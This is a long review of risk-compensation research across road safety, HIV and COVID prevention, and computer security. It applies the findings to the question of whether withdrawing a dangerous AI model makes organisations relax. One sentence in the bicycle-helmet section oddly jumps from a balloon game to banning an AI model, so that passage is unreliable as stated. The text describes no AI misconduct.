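Taxi drivers in Oslo responded in a similar way. On the route between the city and the airport, those with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. Taxi drivers have unusually good reasons to compensate, since they drive all day, learn what the brakes can do and earn more by arriving sooner.

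Experience of the brakes seems to affect how people drive. In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, Grant and Smiley found that those who had been shown the extra control the brakes gave them drove faster through curves, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal more forcefully than those who hadn't.

Crash records from ordinary drivers are harder to interpret. Leonard Evans, the critic of Wilde's theory, and Gerrish studied two-car crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, which left almost no net gain. A car that stops unusually quickly is a hazard to a follower with ordinary brakes, so the increase in being hit from behind needn't involve recklessness. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving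 car in front. Evans and Gerrish took this as a sign that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster or followed more closely.

In Australia, Delaney and Newstead found that cars with antilock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but ran off the road about 36 percent more often, with no change in total risk. Drivers taking more risks could explain this, but so could the brakes themselves, because a driver who can still steer in a panic can swerve around an obstacle and off the road.

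Theory predicts less compensation for airbags, but the early evidence suggested otherwise. Hoffer and Millner found that after 21 American car models gained a driver's airbag as standard equipment, injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of the models and collision damage claims rose for 18. A later analysis by Peterson and colleagues found a rise in injury claims in two of four yearly comparisons. They also studied fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993 and concluded that drivers with airbags were more aggressive. But the cars were not assigned at random, and a later study that Vertlib and colleagues cite attributed the result to the kind of people who chose cars with airbags. The Oslo researchers, who compared airbags and anti-lock brakes directly, found more compensation for anti-lock brakes.

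Electronic stability control is a newer test. It brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, so drivers usually don't notice it in everyday driving. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) pooled the results of many studies and found that the system reduced the crashes it is meant to prevent by 38 to 75 percent. These are rollovers, crashes in which a car leaves the road, and crashes involving only one vehicle. Drivers could have offset much of the benefit only if it was very large to begin with.

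af Wåhlberg and Dorn themselves doubt that the system works quite that well, because the results vary widely and most of the studies share a weakness. Researchers seldom know how far each car has travelled. They therefore compare the crashes that stability control should prevent with crashes that it shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars with the system had 50 rollovers and were hit from behind 100 times, while cars without it had 100 of each. The system appears to halve rollovers. But suppose its drivers also braked later and harder, so that other cars hit them from behind 125 times. The same 50 rollovers would now look like a 60 percent reduction. In this case risk compensation would make the device look better. The studies also can't separate the effect of the system from the habits of people who choose to buy it, or detect slow changes in how they drive.

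One type of crash can fall sharply while total crashes fall only modestly. In Canadian data from the same meta-analysis, the crashes that stability control targets fell by 41 percent, while all crashes fell by about 10 percent. A driver who thought the 41 percent figure applied to all crashes would overestimate the protection about fourfold.

### Cars that share the driving

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 19 studies on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, when the system was on. Their mental workload did not change significantly.

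That combination doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that automation frees up mental capacity and drivers use it for other things. They may look away because they feel protected, or because supervising a machine is dull. Habit also seems to play a part. In two of the road studies that Vasta and Biondi include, drivers with experience of these systems paid more attention to other tasks while using them.

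Drivers also often overestimate what partial automation can do, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which reviews 59 studies. Some believed, for instance, that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, would respond to traffic lights. Drivers who trusted a system too much paid less attention and were more likely to use a phone.

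The Department for Transport describes a Canadian survey of 369 drivers in which people who thought they understood their system trusted it more, but people who did well on a test of how it worked did not. Trust generally grew with use. In one study, a drive on real roads made people trust the car less in situations it couldn't handle, including some they hadn't met on the drive. In a survey of Tesla owners and others in China, longer use was associated with trust that may have exceeded what the system could do.

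These studies closely match Klebelsberg's distinction between being safe and feeling safe, because they measure both what a system can do and what people think it can do. Drivers who look away from the road have clearly dropped a precaution, but most of these studies don't follow drivers long enough to show how many extra crashes this causes, or whether those crashes outnumber the ones that automation prevents.

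### The argument over bicycle helmets

Researchers have argued about helmets more bitterly than about almost any other safety device, partly because campaigners cite their work for and against compulsory helmet laws. The strangest result comes from Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They pretended to test the eye movements of 80 people, giving each a camera fixed to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money, which they lost if the balloon burst before they banked it.

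People wearing helmets pumped the balloons that didn't burst an average of 40 times, compared with 31 for people wearing caps. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking. The helmets offered no protection in the on-screen balloon task, so Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing one had unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them more willing to take risks in general. If that is right, a ban on one AI model could make people careless about unrelated dangers.

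The helmet experiment is weak evidence because its sample was small and experiments on this kind of unconscious influence have often failed when other laboratories repeated them. The balloon game is also an odd measure of recklessness. If the balloon was equally likely to burst at any point up to the maximum of 128 pumps, the best strategy was to stop at about 64. Both groups stopped well short of that on average, so the helmet wearers were arguably playing better by taking more risk.

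In an earlier study, from 2007, Walker rode around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors on his bicycle, sometimes wearing a helmet, and recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him. Drivers passed closer when he wore the helmet. Perhaps they thought he was better protected, or more experienced and less likely to wobble.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. After adjusting for vehicle size, city and his distance from the kerb, they found that drivers left 5.8 centimetres less room on average when he wore a helmet. About 5 percent of drivers came within a metre, a common legal or recommended minimum, when he wore a helmet, compared with 4 percent when he didn't. That difference could easily be chance. At cut-offs of 1.5 and 2 metres, the difference was statistically significant.

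A reply, *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2018), argues that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards information, and that a slightly different definition of "close" reverses the conclusion. It calculates that when the cyclist wore a helmet, the whole range of passing distances shifted towards the cyclist by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

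Both sides agree that drivers left slightly less room, and that only about 110 passes came within a metre, too few to show whether dangerous passes became more common. They disagree about whether a small average shift matters when most passes are well clear of the cyclist. It matters if near misses and collisions are extreme cases of the same passing behaviour, but much less if collisions come from a few drivers who never saw the bicycle.

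Most other helmet research doesn't support risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen gave no support, three were mixed, and two, both by Walker, were supportive. In ten of the studies, people with helmets seemed to ride more safely than people without.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 of the 23 studies used surveys or crash records, which mostly compare people who choose helmets with people who don't. Cautious people tend to choose helmets, so this comparison would hide a good deal of risk compensation. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Esmaeilikia and colleagues consider these the best studies, and none of them supported the theory.

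Researchers disagree about what the bicycle helmet experiments show. In one Norwegian experiment, regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets, while people who weren't used to helmets did not speed up when they put one on. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without protection is no evidence that people speed up with it. Their logic is correct, but regular users might have sped up years earlier, when they first wore helmets, and an afternoon's experiment couldn't detect that. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, complain of "a false conclusion and uncritical citations" in this literature.

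Helmets protect cyclists even if wearing one changes how they ride. In *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty (2023) reviewed the main meta-analyses. The largest covered 55 studies and found that cyclists who crashed had 60 percent lower odds of a serious head injury if they were wearing a helmet. Such figures cover only cyclists who crashed, so they wouldn't show whether helmets cause more crashes. But another meta-analysis in the review found fewer serious head injuries after compulsory helmet laws came in.

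### What could apply to a ban

Changes to the road itself, such as new street lighting, are more like a ban than devices are. Drivers can see the difference and are free to speed up. According to Elvik's figures, quoted by Vrolix, new lighting still reduces fatal accidents after dark by an average of 64 percent and injury accidents by 28 percent, although about a fifth of the individual estimates showed more accidents. But lighting probably removes a much larger share of the danger than withdrawing one AI model among many does.

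Sweden provides a rare example of a warning effect. When it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, apparently because people expected trouble and drove very carefully. Both returned to their earlier levels within about a year. A ban on an AI model might also frighten people into taking more care for a while. The effect would probably wear off sooner, because Swedish drivers were reminded of the change every time they pulled out of a side street, while a security team would have no reminder once news coverage stopped.

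The shift of harm onto other people could also carry over to AI withdrawals and bans, because it doesn't depend on what the driver feels. A driver who goes faster because of a seat belt endangers pedestrians. A hospital that patches its software more slowly after a ban puts its patients' records at risk, and the patients have no say in the decision. Measuring risk compensation only in the organisations that relaxed would miss this harm. Walker's overtaking study suggests that people can also respond to a precaution someone else has taken, though he found a difference in passing distance of only a few centimetres.

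The evidence about misplaced trust should also apply to AI model bans. People who have read about a ban may believe they understand what it achieved, just as drivers believe they understand their cars, but they have fewer chances than drivers to find out they are wrong.

The results for anti-lock brakes, go-karts and partial automation are much less useful for predicting how people will respond to a ban, because people could test those devices for themselves, which they can't do with a ban. The Munich taxi study of anti-lock brakes is therefore weak evidence that a ban's benefits will disappear.

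Research on safety devices that drivers can't feel also doesn't settle whether people take more risks after an AI model is banned, because people hear about the ban. Road research provides little evidence about protection that people know about only from the news.

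## What has health research found?

Health researchers have studied how people behave when they learn from the news that a danger is receding, a question that road research could not settle. Most of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and it is mixed. People seldom dropped other precautions because they had been vaccinated themselves. Some studies found that people became less careful when they heard that protection was coming, or as more people around them got vaccinated, but those studies are the hardest to interpret.

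### Pills that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. It doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections. If users feel safe and stop using condoms, we would expect them to catch more syphilis, gonorrhoea and chlamydia, even as HIV becomes rarer.

Trials don't clearly show that people who take PrEP, a pill that prevents HIV, catch more of the other sexually transmitted infections. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) cites a meta-analysis that pooled four trials for syphilis and five each for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. People in the PrEP groups were 8 percent more likely to catch syphilis than people who took a placebo or no pill, 7 percent more likely to catch gonorrhoea and 3 percent less likely to catch chlamydia. All three differences could easily be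 chance. For gonorrhoea, the true figure could be anything from 18 percent less likely to 39 percent more likely.

A review of observational studies did find risk compensation among PrEP users. Mantzari and colleagues put more trust in the randomised trials, which are less open to bias. That is usually right, but in a blinded trial nobody knows who has the real drug, so both groups should feel equally safe and behave alike. Such a trial could find no difference even if everyone who later knowingly took the drug stopped using condoms. The meta-analysis combined placebo trials with trials in which the comparison group took nothing, so its result is only a weak test of risk compensation.

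*Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) argues that a blinded trial can measure a vaccine's effect correctly and still overestimate the protection people get in ordinary life. Suppose a vaccine halves the chance of infection from each contact, so a blinded trial reports 50 percent protection. If people who know they have been vaccinated then meet 50 percent more people, their risk falls by only about 25 percent, which means the extra contact offsets about half of the vaccine's protection.

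A proper test would compare people who believe that PrEP works with people who believe it doesn't, but *Give PrEP a chance* points out that this would be unethical. Researchers therefore rely on open-label studies, in which everyone knows they are taking the real drug. One systematic review found no sign of risk compensation in these studies, though the participants had counselling and had already been through a trial. Another review found signs that condom use fell, perhaps only among men who were already having sex without condoms. About half of the 41 people interviewed in the PROUD study said they had started taking more risks.

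Infection counts from open-label studies are also hard to interpret. Clinics test PrEP users regularly and at several places on the body, so they find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. The infections are also concentrated in a minority of users. In one analysis, a quarter of participants accounted for more than three quarters of all infections, so an average would not describe most users well.

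*Give PrEP a chance* discusses Holt and Murphy's suggestion that people who don't take PrEP might become less careful because so many others do. This idea applies directly to bans, because the public after a ban would also be reacting to a safer environment without having any new protection of their own. In the places Holt and Murphy discuss, new HIV infections fell anyway, because enough people were taking PrEP consistently. Holt and Murphy recommended tracking how safe non-users feel as well as what they do.

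### Has the theory held back useful medicine?

*Give PrEP a chance* argues that fear of risk compensation has done more harm than risk compensation itself. Critics raised the same worry about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, needle exchanges and the morning-after pill. In 2015, despite strong evidence that PrEP worked, some writers defended the delay in offering it, saying that officials knew too little about people's "own responsibility to use a condom". The paper describes this as moral disapproval of sex presented as a question about evidence.

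It also argues that behaviour counts as risk compensation only if it makes the drug less effective against HIV. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to offer PrEP, but a health service would still have to treat any extra cases of syphilis, even if HIV continued to fall.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, met similar objections. Mantzari and colleagues cite a systematic review of 20 studies that found no link between vaccination and risky sexual behaviour. Vaccinated people were in fact less likely to have unprotected sex, judging by both their own accounts and their infection rates. This is strong evidence against a large increase in risky behaviour, but weaker evidence that the vaccine makes people more careful, since people who get vaccinated may have been more careful to begin with.

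Mantzari and colleagues rely on five systematic reviews. Two cover helmets, for cycling and skiing, and the others cover PrEP, HPV vaccination and male circumcision to prevent HIV. None found convincing evidence of risk compensation, although the circumcision review included only a few studies. They repeat Pless's description of the theory as a dead horse and say it now "needs burying" because it slows the adoption of useful measures. Early in the pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization warned that unnecessary medical masks could create "a false sense of security".

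That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Mantzari and colleagues ask whether a measure leaves the population worse off on average, and they accept that some people may partly offset its benefits. A measure that lost 40 percent of its benefit would still pass their test, because the population would be better off overall. This may be the right test for a government deciding whether to withdraw an AI model, but a hospital deciding how much protection it still needs afterwards also has to account for the lost benefit.

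The five reviews don't cover whether a safety feature on one product makes people less careful with similar products that lack it. Viscusi thought he had found this effect with child-proof caps, based on poisonings from aspirin and other painkillers. Poisonings from painkillers without the caps would rise if families became careless, but also if they kept more of those painkillers at home, so a rise alone can't establish carelessness.

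### Masks and distance

Mantzari and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews of masks and respiratory infections for evidence on whether masks made people careless about other precautions. They found six randomised trials that had also measured hand hygiene, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents in Hong Kong, the United States, Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Masks didn't reduce hand washing or sanitising in any of them, and in two trials the mask groups reported washing their hands more.

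These trials are a poor test of the theory because their designers wanted to know whether masks and clean hands prevent infection. In three of them, everyone in the mask group also got soap or hand sanitiser, which would hide any tendency to wash their hands less. None of the 22 reviews included a study of physical distancing, which is more tempting to drop than hand washing because it is much more of a nuisance.

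A later review, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), did cover distancing. It examined 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more.

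The field experiments are a better guide to how people behaved than the laboratory experiments, although the laboratory experiments were more precise. In nearly all the field experiments, people didn't know they were being studied, and the virus was a real danger. Most of the laboratory experiments asked people to choose a distance on a screen or move around in virtual reality, where nobody could infect them. Even *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, which supports risk compensation, calls the compensation "at best partial".

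One laboratory experiment suggests that some of the apparent risk compensation around masks was actually avoidance of unmasked people. The researchers also measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't involved. Participants kept about that distance from people in masks and moved further away from people without them. Comparing only those two groups would have made participants look careless around people in masks. A study of an AI ban could make the same mistake. If a company doubled its monitoring because of one model and returned to its usual level after the ban, measurements that began during the scare would show only a decline.

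Mask mandates are more like bans than individual mask-wearing is, because a mandate changes everyone's surroundings at once. Millest and colleagues found ten natural experiments on mask policies and movement. After the policy took effect, people went out more in five of them, went out about as much as before in four, and stayed in more in one. Millest and colleagues suggest that people may have felt safer because they expected others to be wearing masks.

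Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and the different dates of mask orders in American states and counties. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants, where people take their masks off to eat. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the virus spread more or less as a result. If masks made a trip to the shops safer, some of the extra trips were a benefit of the policy.

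### News that a vaccine was coming

The closest parallel to a ban is an experiment in which people only read about protection. For *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance*, Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) surveyed a large representative sample in Sweden. They published their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick convenient results afterwards. They gave some participants information about the safety, effectiveness and availability of the coming vaccines. The information made people less willing to keep their distance, follow hygiene advice and stay at home, and made them expect life to return to normal sooner.

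The experiment is good evidence that news of protection can weaken people's willingness to take precautions, because reading about vaccines had not made anyone safer. It is much weaker evidence about their later behavior, because it measured only willingness, in a survey. People may be less willing to stay at home while they read about vaccines but still stay at home the next day.

*Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (2023) models people who weigh the burden of distancing against the risk of infection. It predicts that they distance more, not less, when they are confident that a vaccine will come before the epidemic has run its course. If a vaccine will arrive next month, staying at home until then could prevent an infection altogether, but with no vaccine in sight, it may only postpone one.

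Andersson and colleagues' participants did the opposite. They may have felt that the emergency was nearly over, or that a few more weeks of caution would make little difference. The model's logic would also apply to a withdrawal announced in advance. If a dangerous AI system is going offline on Friday, a hospital has a good reason to pay for extra monitoring until then, but its staff may start relaxing on the Monday before.

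Real news seems to have had less effect than the experiment suggests. On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was 90 percent effective. *Good news reduces trust in government and its efficacy* (Hargreaves Heap, Koop and colleagues, 2021) compares answers from a survey in the United States and Britain that happened to finish just before the announcement with answers from new people surveyed from 19 to 22 November. The analysis covered 1,381 Americans and 1,236 Britons.

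Willingness to follow the guidelines barely changed. On a four-point scale, it fell by 0.03 points in the United States and didn't change in Britain. Allowing for sampling error, an average fall of more than about 0.15 points is unlikely in either country. Willingness fell by 0.13 points among Americans who followed the news closely, but there were only 605 of them, so that could easily be chance. Trust in government fell in both countries, although each government's only response to the news had been to praise it.

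The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys questioned different people, Britain was in lockdown throughout, and the second survey came ten days after the announcement. But the delay is also useful, because the Pfizer study shows that even front-page news around the world had no large effect on willingness to comply ten days later. The experiment by Andersson and colleagues is the better evidence that news can reassure people, because they controlled who read the information. Both results could be right if the effect is small or wears off quickly.

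Messages about immunity after an infection also affected people's stated intentions. *A call for caution regarding infection-acquired COVID-19 immunity* reports average intentions to keep a distance of 3.98 in a control group of 480 people and 3.70 in an "Immunity" group of 403, a modest difference of about three tenths of a standard deviation. Intentions to wear a face covering fell by a similar amount, but intentions about hygiene didn't change. In a "Cautious" group of 420, intentions to keep a distance averaged 4.01, almost the same as in the control group. The immunity experiments therefore suggest that the loss of caution depends on how a message is presented.

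Risk compensation could also follow a reassuring test result. Millest and colleagues describe a randomised trial of antibody tests in which learning the result, whether positive or negative, made no significant difference to people's precautions. They also describe a survey at two American universities, where students who took part in a COVID-19 testing programme went to more large indoor gatherings and other risky events. The more a student believed that testing reduced their own risk, the more of these events they attended. This may be risk compensation, but students who go to many parties also have more reason to get tested. The trial avoids this problem because it assigned people to groups at random.

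### What people did after vaccination

In a British survey from early December 2020, before vaccinations began, 40 percent said they would follow COVID-19 guidelines less or not at all once vaccinated (Wright, Steptoe and colleagues, 2021, *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*). Officials sometimes encouraged people to relax. The Dutch health minister said that people could go partying one day after a single dose of the Janssen vaccine, before it could have taken full effect.

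Wright and colleagues found no clear drop in people's reported compliance with COVID-19 rules after vaccination. They used monthly answers from 22,460 British adults between October 2020 and March 2021, and matched people vaccinated in January or February with similar people vaccinated later or not at all. Compliance rose in all groups as the winter wave grew. But the country was in a strict lockdown for much of that time, so people had few opportunities to relax their precautions, and the volunteers in the study were more compliant than average.

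Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu (2022) avoided the lockdown problem in *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*. They asked 765 Britons about 14 precautions, such as washing hands and avoiding crowds, in July 2020 and again in May and June 2021, when restrictions were easing. Vaccinated people did not reduce any of the 14 significantly more than others did.

The study also asked people how protected they felt. Those who had received their second dose more than two weeks earlier rated their protection at 79 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the unvaccinated. In the formula for relaxed defences, b (the believed cut in danger) was large and c (the share of that cut people give back) was close to zero. People can feel much safer and still keep up their precautions, at least while everyone around them does too.

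The cleanest comparison comes from Japan, where the government gave priority for COVID-19 vaccination to people born on or before 1 April 1957. *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination* (Chen, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) used a July 2021 survey of 12,067 people to compare those born just before and just after the cut-off. The slightly older group were 47 percentage points more likely to have had two doses, but the groups otherwise differed little, so any jump in behaviour at the cut-off would probably be due to the vaccine.

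Chen and colleagues found no significant jump in any of 14 behaviours. For mask-wearing, they could rule out a fall of more than about 6 percentage points. They were much less certain about the share of people who avoided going outside, which vaccination could have lowered by as much as 13 points or raised by as much as 26. The results apply to people in their mid-sixties in a country where nearly everyone wore a mask without being legally required to. Younger people in a place where mask-wearing was less of a habit might have reacted differently.

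All three studies compare vaccinated people with people who weren't yet vaccinated, or who were less likely to be. This is a good way to measure how a person's own vaccination changes their behavior. But if the vaccination campaign made everyone relax equally, including people still waiting for a dose, the studies would find no difference between the groups. They therefore can't detect a response shared by the whole population, which is the kind that matters for AI withdrawals because a ban reaches everyone on the same day.

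*COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* (Buckell, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used the national infection survey to test whether people had more contacts after they, or a vulnerable relative in their household, were vaccinated. Among 161,309 adults under 65, contacts didn't increase after a person's own vaccination, apart from a brief rise that was probably due to the appointment itself. Among 7,626 people who had not yet had a dose, contacts also changed little after the relative's vaccination.

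The results for vaccination in the wider population were very different. In a sample of 501,679 people, contacts rose as local vaccination rates rose, most sharply while coverage went from 5 to 25 percent and the most vulnerable were getting their first doses. The estimated chance of any physical contact with someone over 70 in the past week rose from almost zero to 10–15 percent. The share of working people who went out to work rose from 18 to 62 percent. Buckell and colleagues concluded that people had compensated for other people's vaccinations.

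If that is correct, it is the best evidence that people relax when their surroundings become safer. But vaccination rates rose in the same months that Britain came out of its winter lockdown. Buckell and colleagues adjusted for regional trends over time, and they accept that some people may have been following new official guidance. They also estimate that the share of workers commuting by public transport fell from 43 to 7 percent as vaccination rose, which looks odd because the average over the whole period was 11 percent. The model may not have fully separated the effect of vaccination from everything else that was changing.

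Liang, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Human mobility increased with vaccine coverage*, estimated how much increased movement offset the protection from vaccination, using Google's data on people's movements and vaccination and infection figures from 107 countries. When the share of people with at least one dose rose by 10 percentage points, visits to workplaces rose by 1.4 points, to shops and leisure venues by 3.6 points and to grocery stores and pharmacies by 4.3 points. The increases were larger in poorer countries and early in a vaccination campaign.

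Liang and colleagues estimated the offset by calculating how much vaccination slowed case growth, first ignoring people's movement and then allowing for it. They concluded that extra visits to shops and leisure venues had reduced vaccines' effect on case growth by about 33 percent. The reduction was 26 percent for visits to transit stations and 15 percent for visits to grocery stores and pharmacies. By this estimate, vaccination campaigns kept at least two thirds of their benefit.

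These percentages are accurate only if the effect of vaccines can be separated from the effect of reopening. Liang and colleagues adjusted for an index of government restrictions, but an index can't capture everything that brings people out of their homes after a year of lockdowns. Vaccines also removed much of the danger, so going out more was not always a lapse. A grandmother who resumed seeing her family after her second dose was using that safety for something she valued.

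### Why the results differ

The studies that found risk compensation mostly concern other people's protection or protection that has not arrived yet. Studies of people's own vaccinations mostly found none. This could mean that people respond more to the general level of danger than to their own defences, which would make risk compensation more of a concern for bans. But it could also reflect the quality of the studies. Researchers can compare a vaccinated person with a similar unvaccinated one, but they can't compare Britain's reopening in the spring of 2021 with the same reopening without a vaccine. Researchers are therefore most likely to mistake some other change for risk compensation in the studies that most closely resemble a ban.

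Studies that ask people what they intend to do find more risk compensation than studies that observe behaviour. The Swedish vaccine experiment, the studies of immunity messages and most of the laboratory work on masks asked people what they would do. Field experiments on masks mostly found no reduction in physical distancing, and people who had told pollsters they would ignore the rules after vaccination seem largely to have followed them. Surveys of past behaviour, including most of the vaccination studies, may miss some risk compensation because people tend to underreport breaking rules. If a survey asked security managers whether they would patch more slowly after a ban, their answers could overstate or understate the slowdown.

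How demanding a precaution is also seems to matter. Hand washing takes only a few seconds, and it did not decline in any of the six mask trials or in the immunity experiments. Keeping away from friends, which is a real sacrifice, did decline in the immunity experiments. However, Andersson and colleagues found less willingness to follow hygiene advice too.

Social pressure and rules may explain many of the null results. Desrichard and colleagues thought people kept up their precautions partly because the authorities and everyone around them still expected them to. During the pandemic, strangers could see when someone stopped wearing a mask, but the public can't see when a company starts installing security fixes a week later than before. After a ban, the only pressure may therefore come from an auditor or an insurer.

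## Do security controls make users and organisations less careful?

Some people say they take less care when technology protects them, but studies that recorded people's computer use have found little difference between those with protection and those without. In one large trial, phishing training seemed to make employees more careless, but a larger trial found a small improvement. There is little research on this question, and *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour* calls Wilde's theory under-explored in this field. Nearly all the studies concern tools that protect a person's own computer or account, whereas a ban takes a tool away from attackers.

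### Why the effect is hard to find

Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, looked for an experiment that could test Wilde's theory on computer users, and concluded that none could be both realistic and ethical. To find out whether antivirus software makes people reckless, researchers would have to let people do dangerous things on their own laptops, some with the software and some without, and an ethics board would not approve that. If the researchers lend out laptops instead, the participants risk nothing of their own. Renaud and Warkentin describe a study in which people ignored security warnings on a researcher's laptop because, they said, their own devices would not be harmed.

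Wilde's theory requires people to judge risk fairly well, which is harder with passwords than with traffic. People also know which security habits experts consider good or bad, so they may change their behaviour, or their answers, to look responsible.

The second objection applies mainly to Wilde's theory, since people who misjudge a danger can still relax because they feel protected. Phishing research avoids the ethical problem. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, and many employers test their staff with harmless imitations. The staff can't tell the imitations from real attacks, so researchers can see how people respond to an apparent danger without exposing them to a real one.

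Attackers also make it hard to tell whether security controls make users less careful, because they change their methods. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) note in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* that writers of malware (malicious software) adapt it to evade security products. If a million people install antivirus software and infections stay level, the users may have become careless or the attackers may have improved their methods.

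Differences between attacks can hide differences in how careful people are. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied ten imitation phishing emails at a US health system in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Only 1.8 percent of recipients fell for the least successful email, about an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent fell for one about holiday policy. A hospital that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in August might wrongly conclude that its staff had become much more careful.

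Infections are also rare and easy to miss. *Measuring Security Practices* monitored the network traffic of 15,291 computers in university housing for six months in 2018. Only 4.5 percent showed signs of compromise, and those could be identified only because the university's equipment inspected traffic for malware. Surveys depend on owners noticing, remembering and admitting to an infection.

Finally, as with bicycle helmets, people who choose protection differ from people who don't. Cautious people may install antivirus software, but so may people who visit risky websites or have already had a virus. This second group would make the software appear to cause carelessness.

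### Antivirus software

In the university housing study, 7 percent of Windows computers with antivirus software became compromised, compared with 4 percent of those without it. *Measuring Security Practices* doesn't conclude from this that antivirus users took enough extra risks to outweigh the software's protection. It points out that most of the compromised computers had, by definition, met malware that antivirus software failed to catch. The university also nominally required students to install antivirus software, so those without it may have been unusual in other ways.

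The same study shows that such comparisons can mislead. Compromised computers installed browser updates faster than clean ones, but the faster updating probably followed the infection rather than causing it, either because the infection frightened the owners or because they updated everything while cleaning up. When the study compared the same computers before and after they were compromised, owners of those running Chrome took an average of 18.9 days to update before the infection and 14.2 days afterwards. For Flash Player, an old program for showing animations, the median delay fell from 6.5 days to zero among the 60 computers with enough data.

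That would be a kind of warning effect, but it follows personal harm, which a ban doesn't involve. It may also be unreliable. Renaud and Warkentin cite another study that found no change in behaviour after people experienced a breach.

*The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) gives the most direct support for risk compensation. In a survey of 1,072 people, users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. This remained true after Jardine adjusted for reverse causality, such as people installing the software because of an incident. Seeing risky email habits as more dangerous was associated with somewhat fewer reported incidents among non-users, but not among users. Perhaps non-users acted on their worries while users relied on the software.

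The difference shrank by about 7 percentage points with each year of use, and after five years Jardine could no longer distinguish users from non-users. People may learn from experience how much the software protects them. But those who kept getting viruses may also have stopped using it, leaving long-term users who were luckier or more careful.

Studies that observe precautions directly give less support to the theory. Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, observed more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 249 people, 114 of them from the observed group. Antivirus users were not significantly more likely than others to have turned off system updates, or to say that they delayed or declined them. They were significantly more likely to have had viruses, which suggests that infections lead people to install antivirus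 software.

Pearman and colleagues thought that some written answers implied risk compensation. One participant wrote, "I like to poke around on the Internet", and wanted something to clean up afterwards. But this person may have already been poking around and installed the software because of it. To count as risk compensation, they would have to visit more risky sites with the software than they would without it, and their answer doesn't show that.

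Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe a larger test by Maier and colleagues, who used network records from home internet connections in 2011. Keeping antivirus software and the operating system up to date correlated little with risky behaviour such as visiting blacklisted websites. Risky behaviour more than doubled the chance that a computer would show signs of trouble, such as sending spam.

The studies of precautions deserve more weight than the infection figures on this question because they measure how careful people are. They could still miss a modest drop in care if cautious people are more likely to install antivirus software.

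### Control over private information

The best experimental evidence that feeling protected changes behaviour comes from privacy research. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, reports three experiments on whether people reveal more about themselves when they feel in control. In the first, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group faced less risk but had less control over their profiles being published, and they answered 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first group.

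A lower chance of publication also makes answering less worthwhile, which could explain the difference. Brandimarte and colleagues checked this by comparing how much the two groups wrote in reply to open-ended questions. They found no significant difference, which suggests that the students had not just lost interest.

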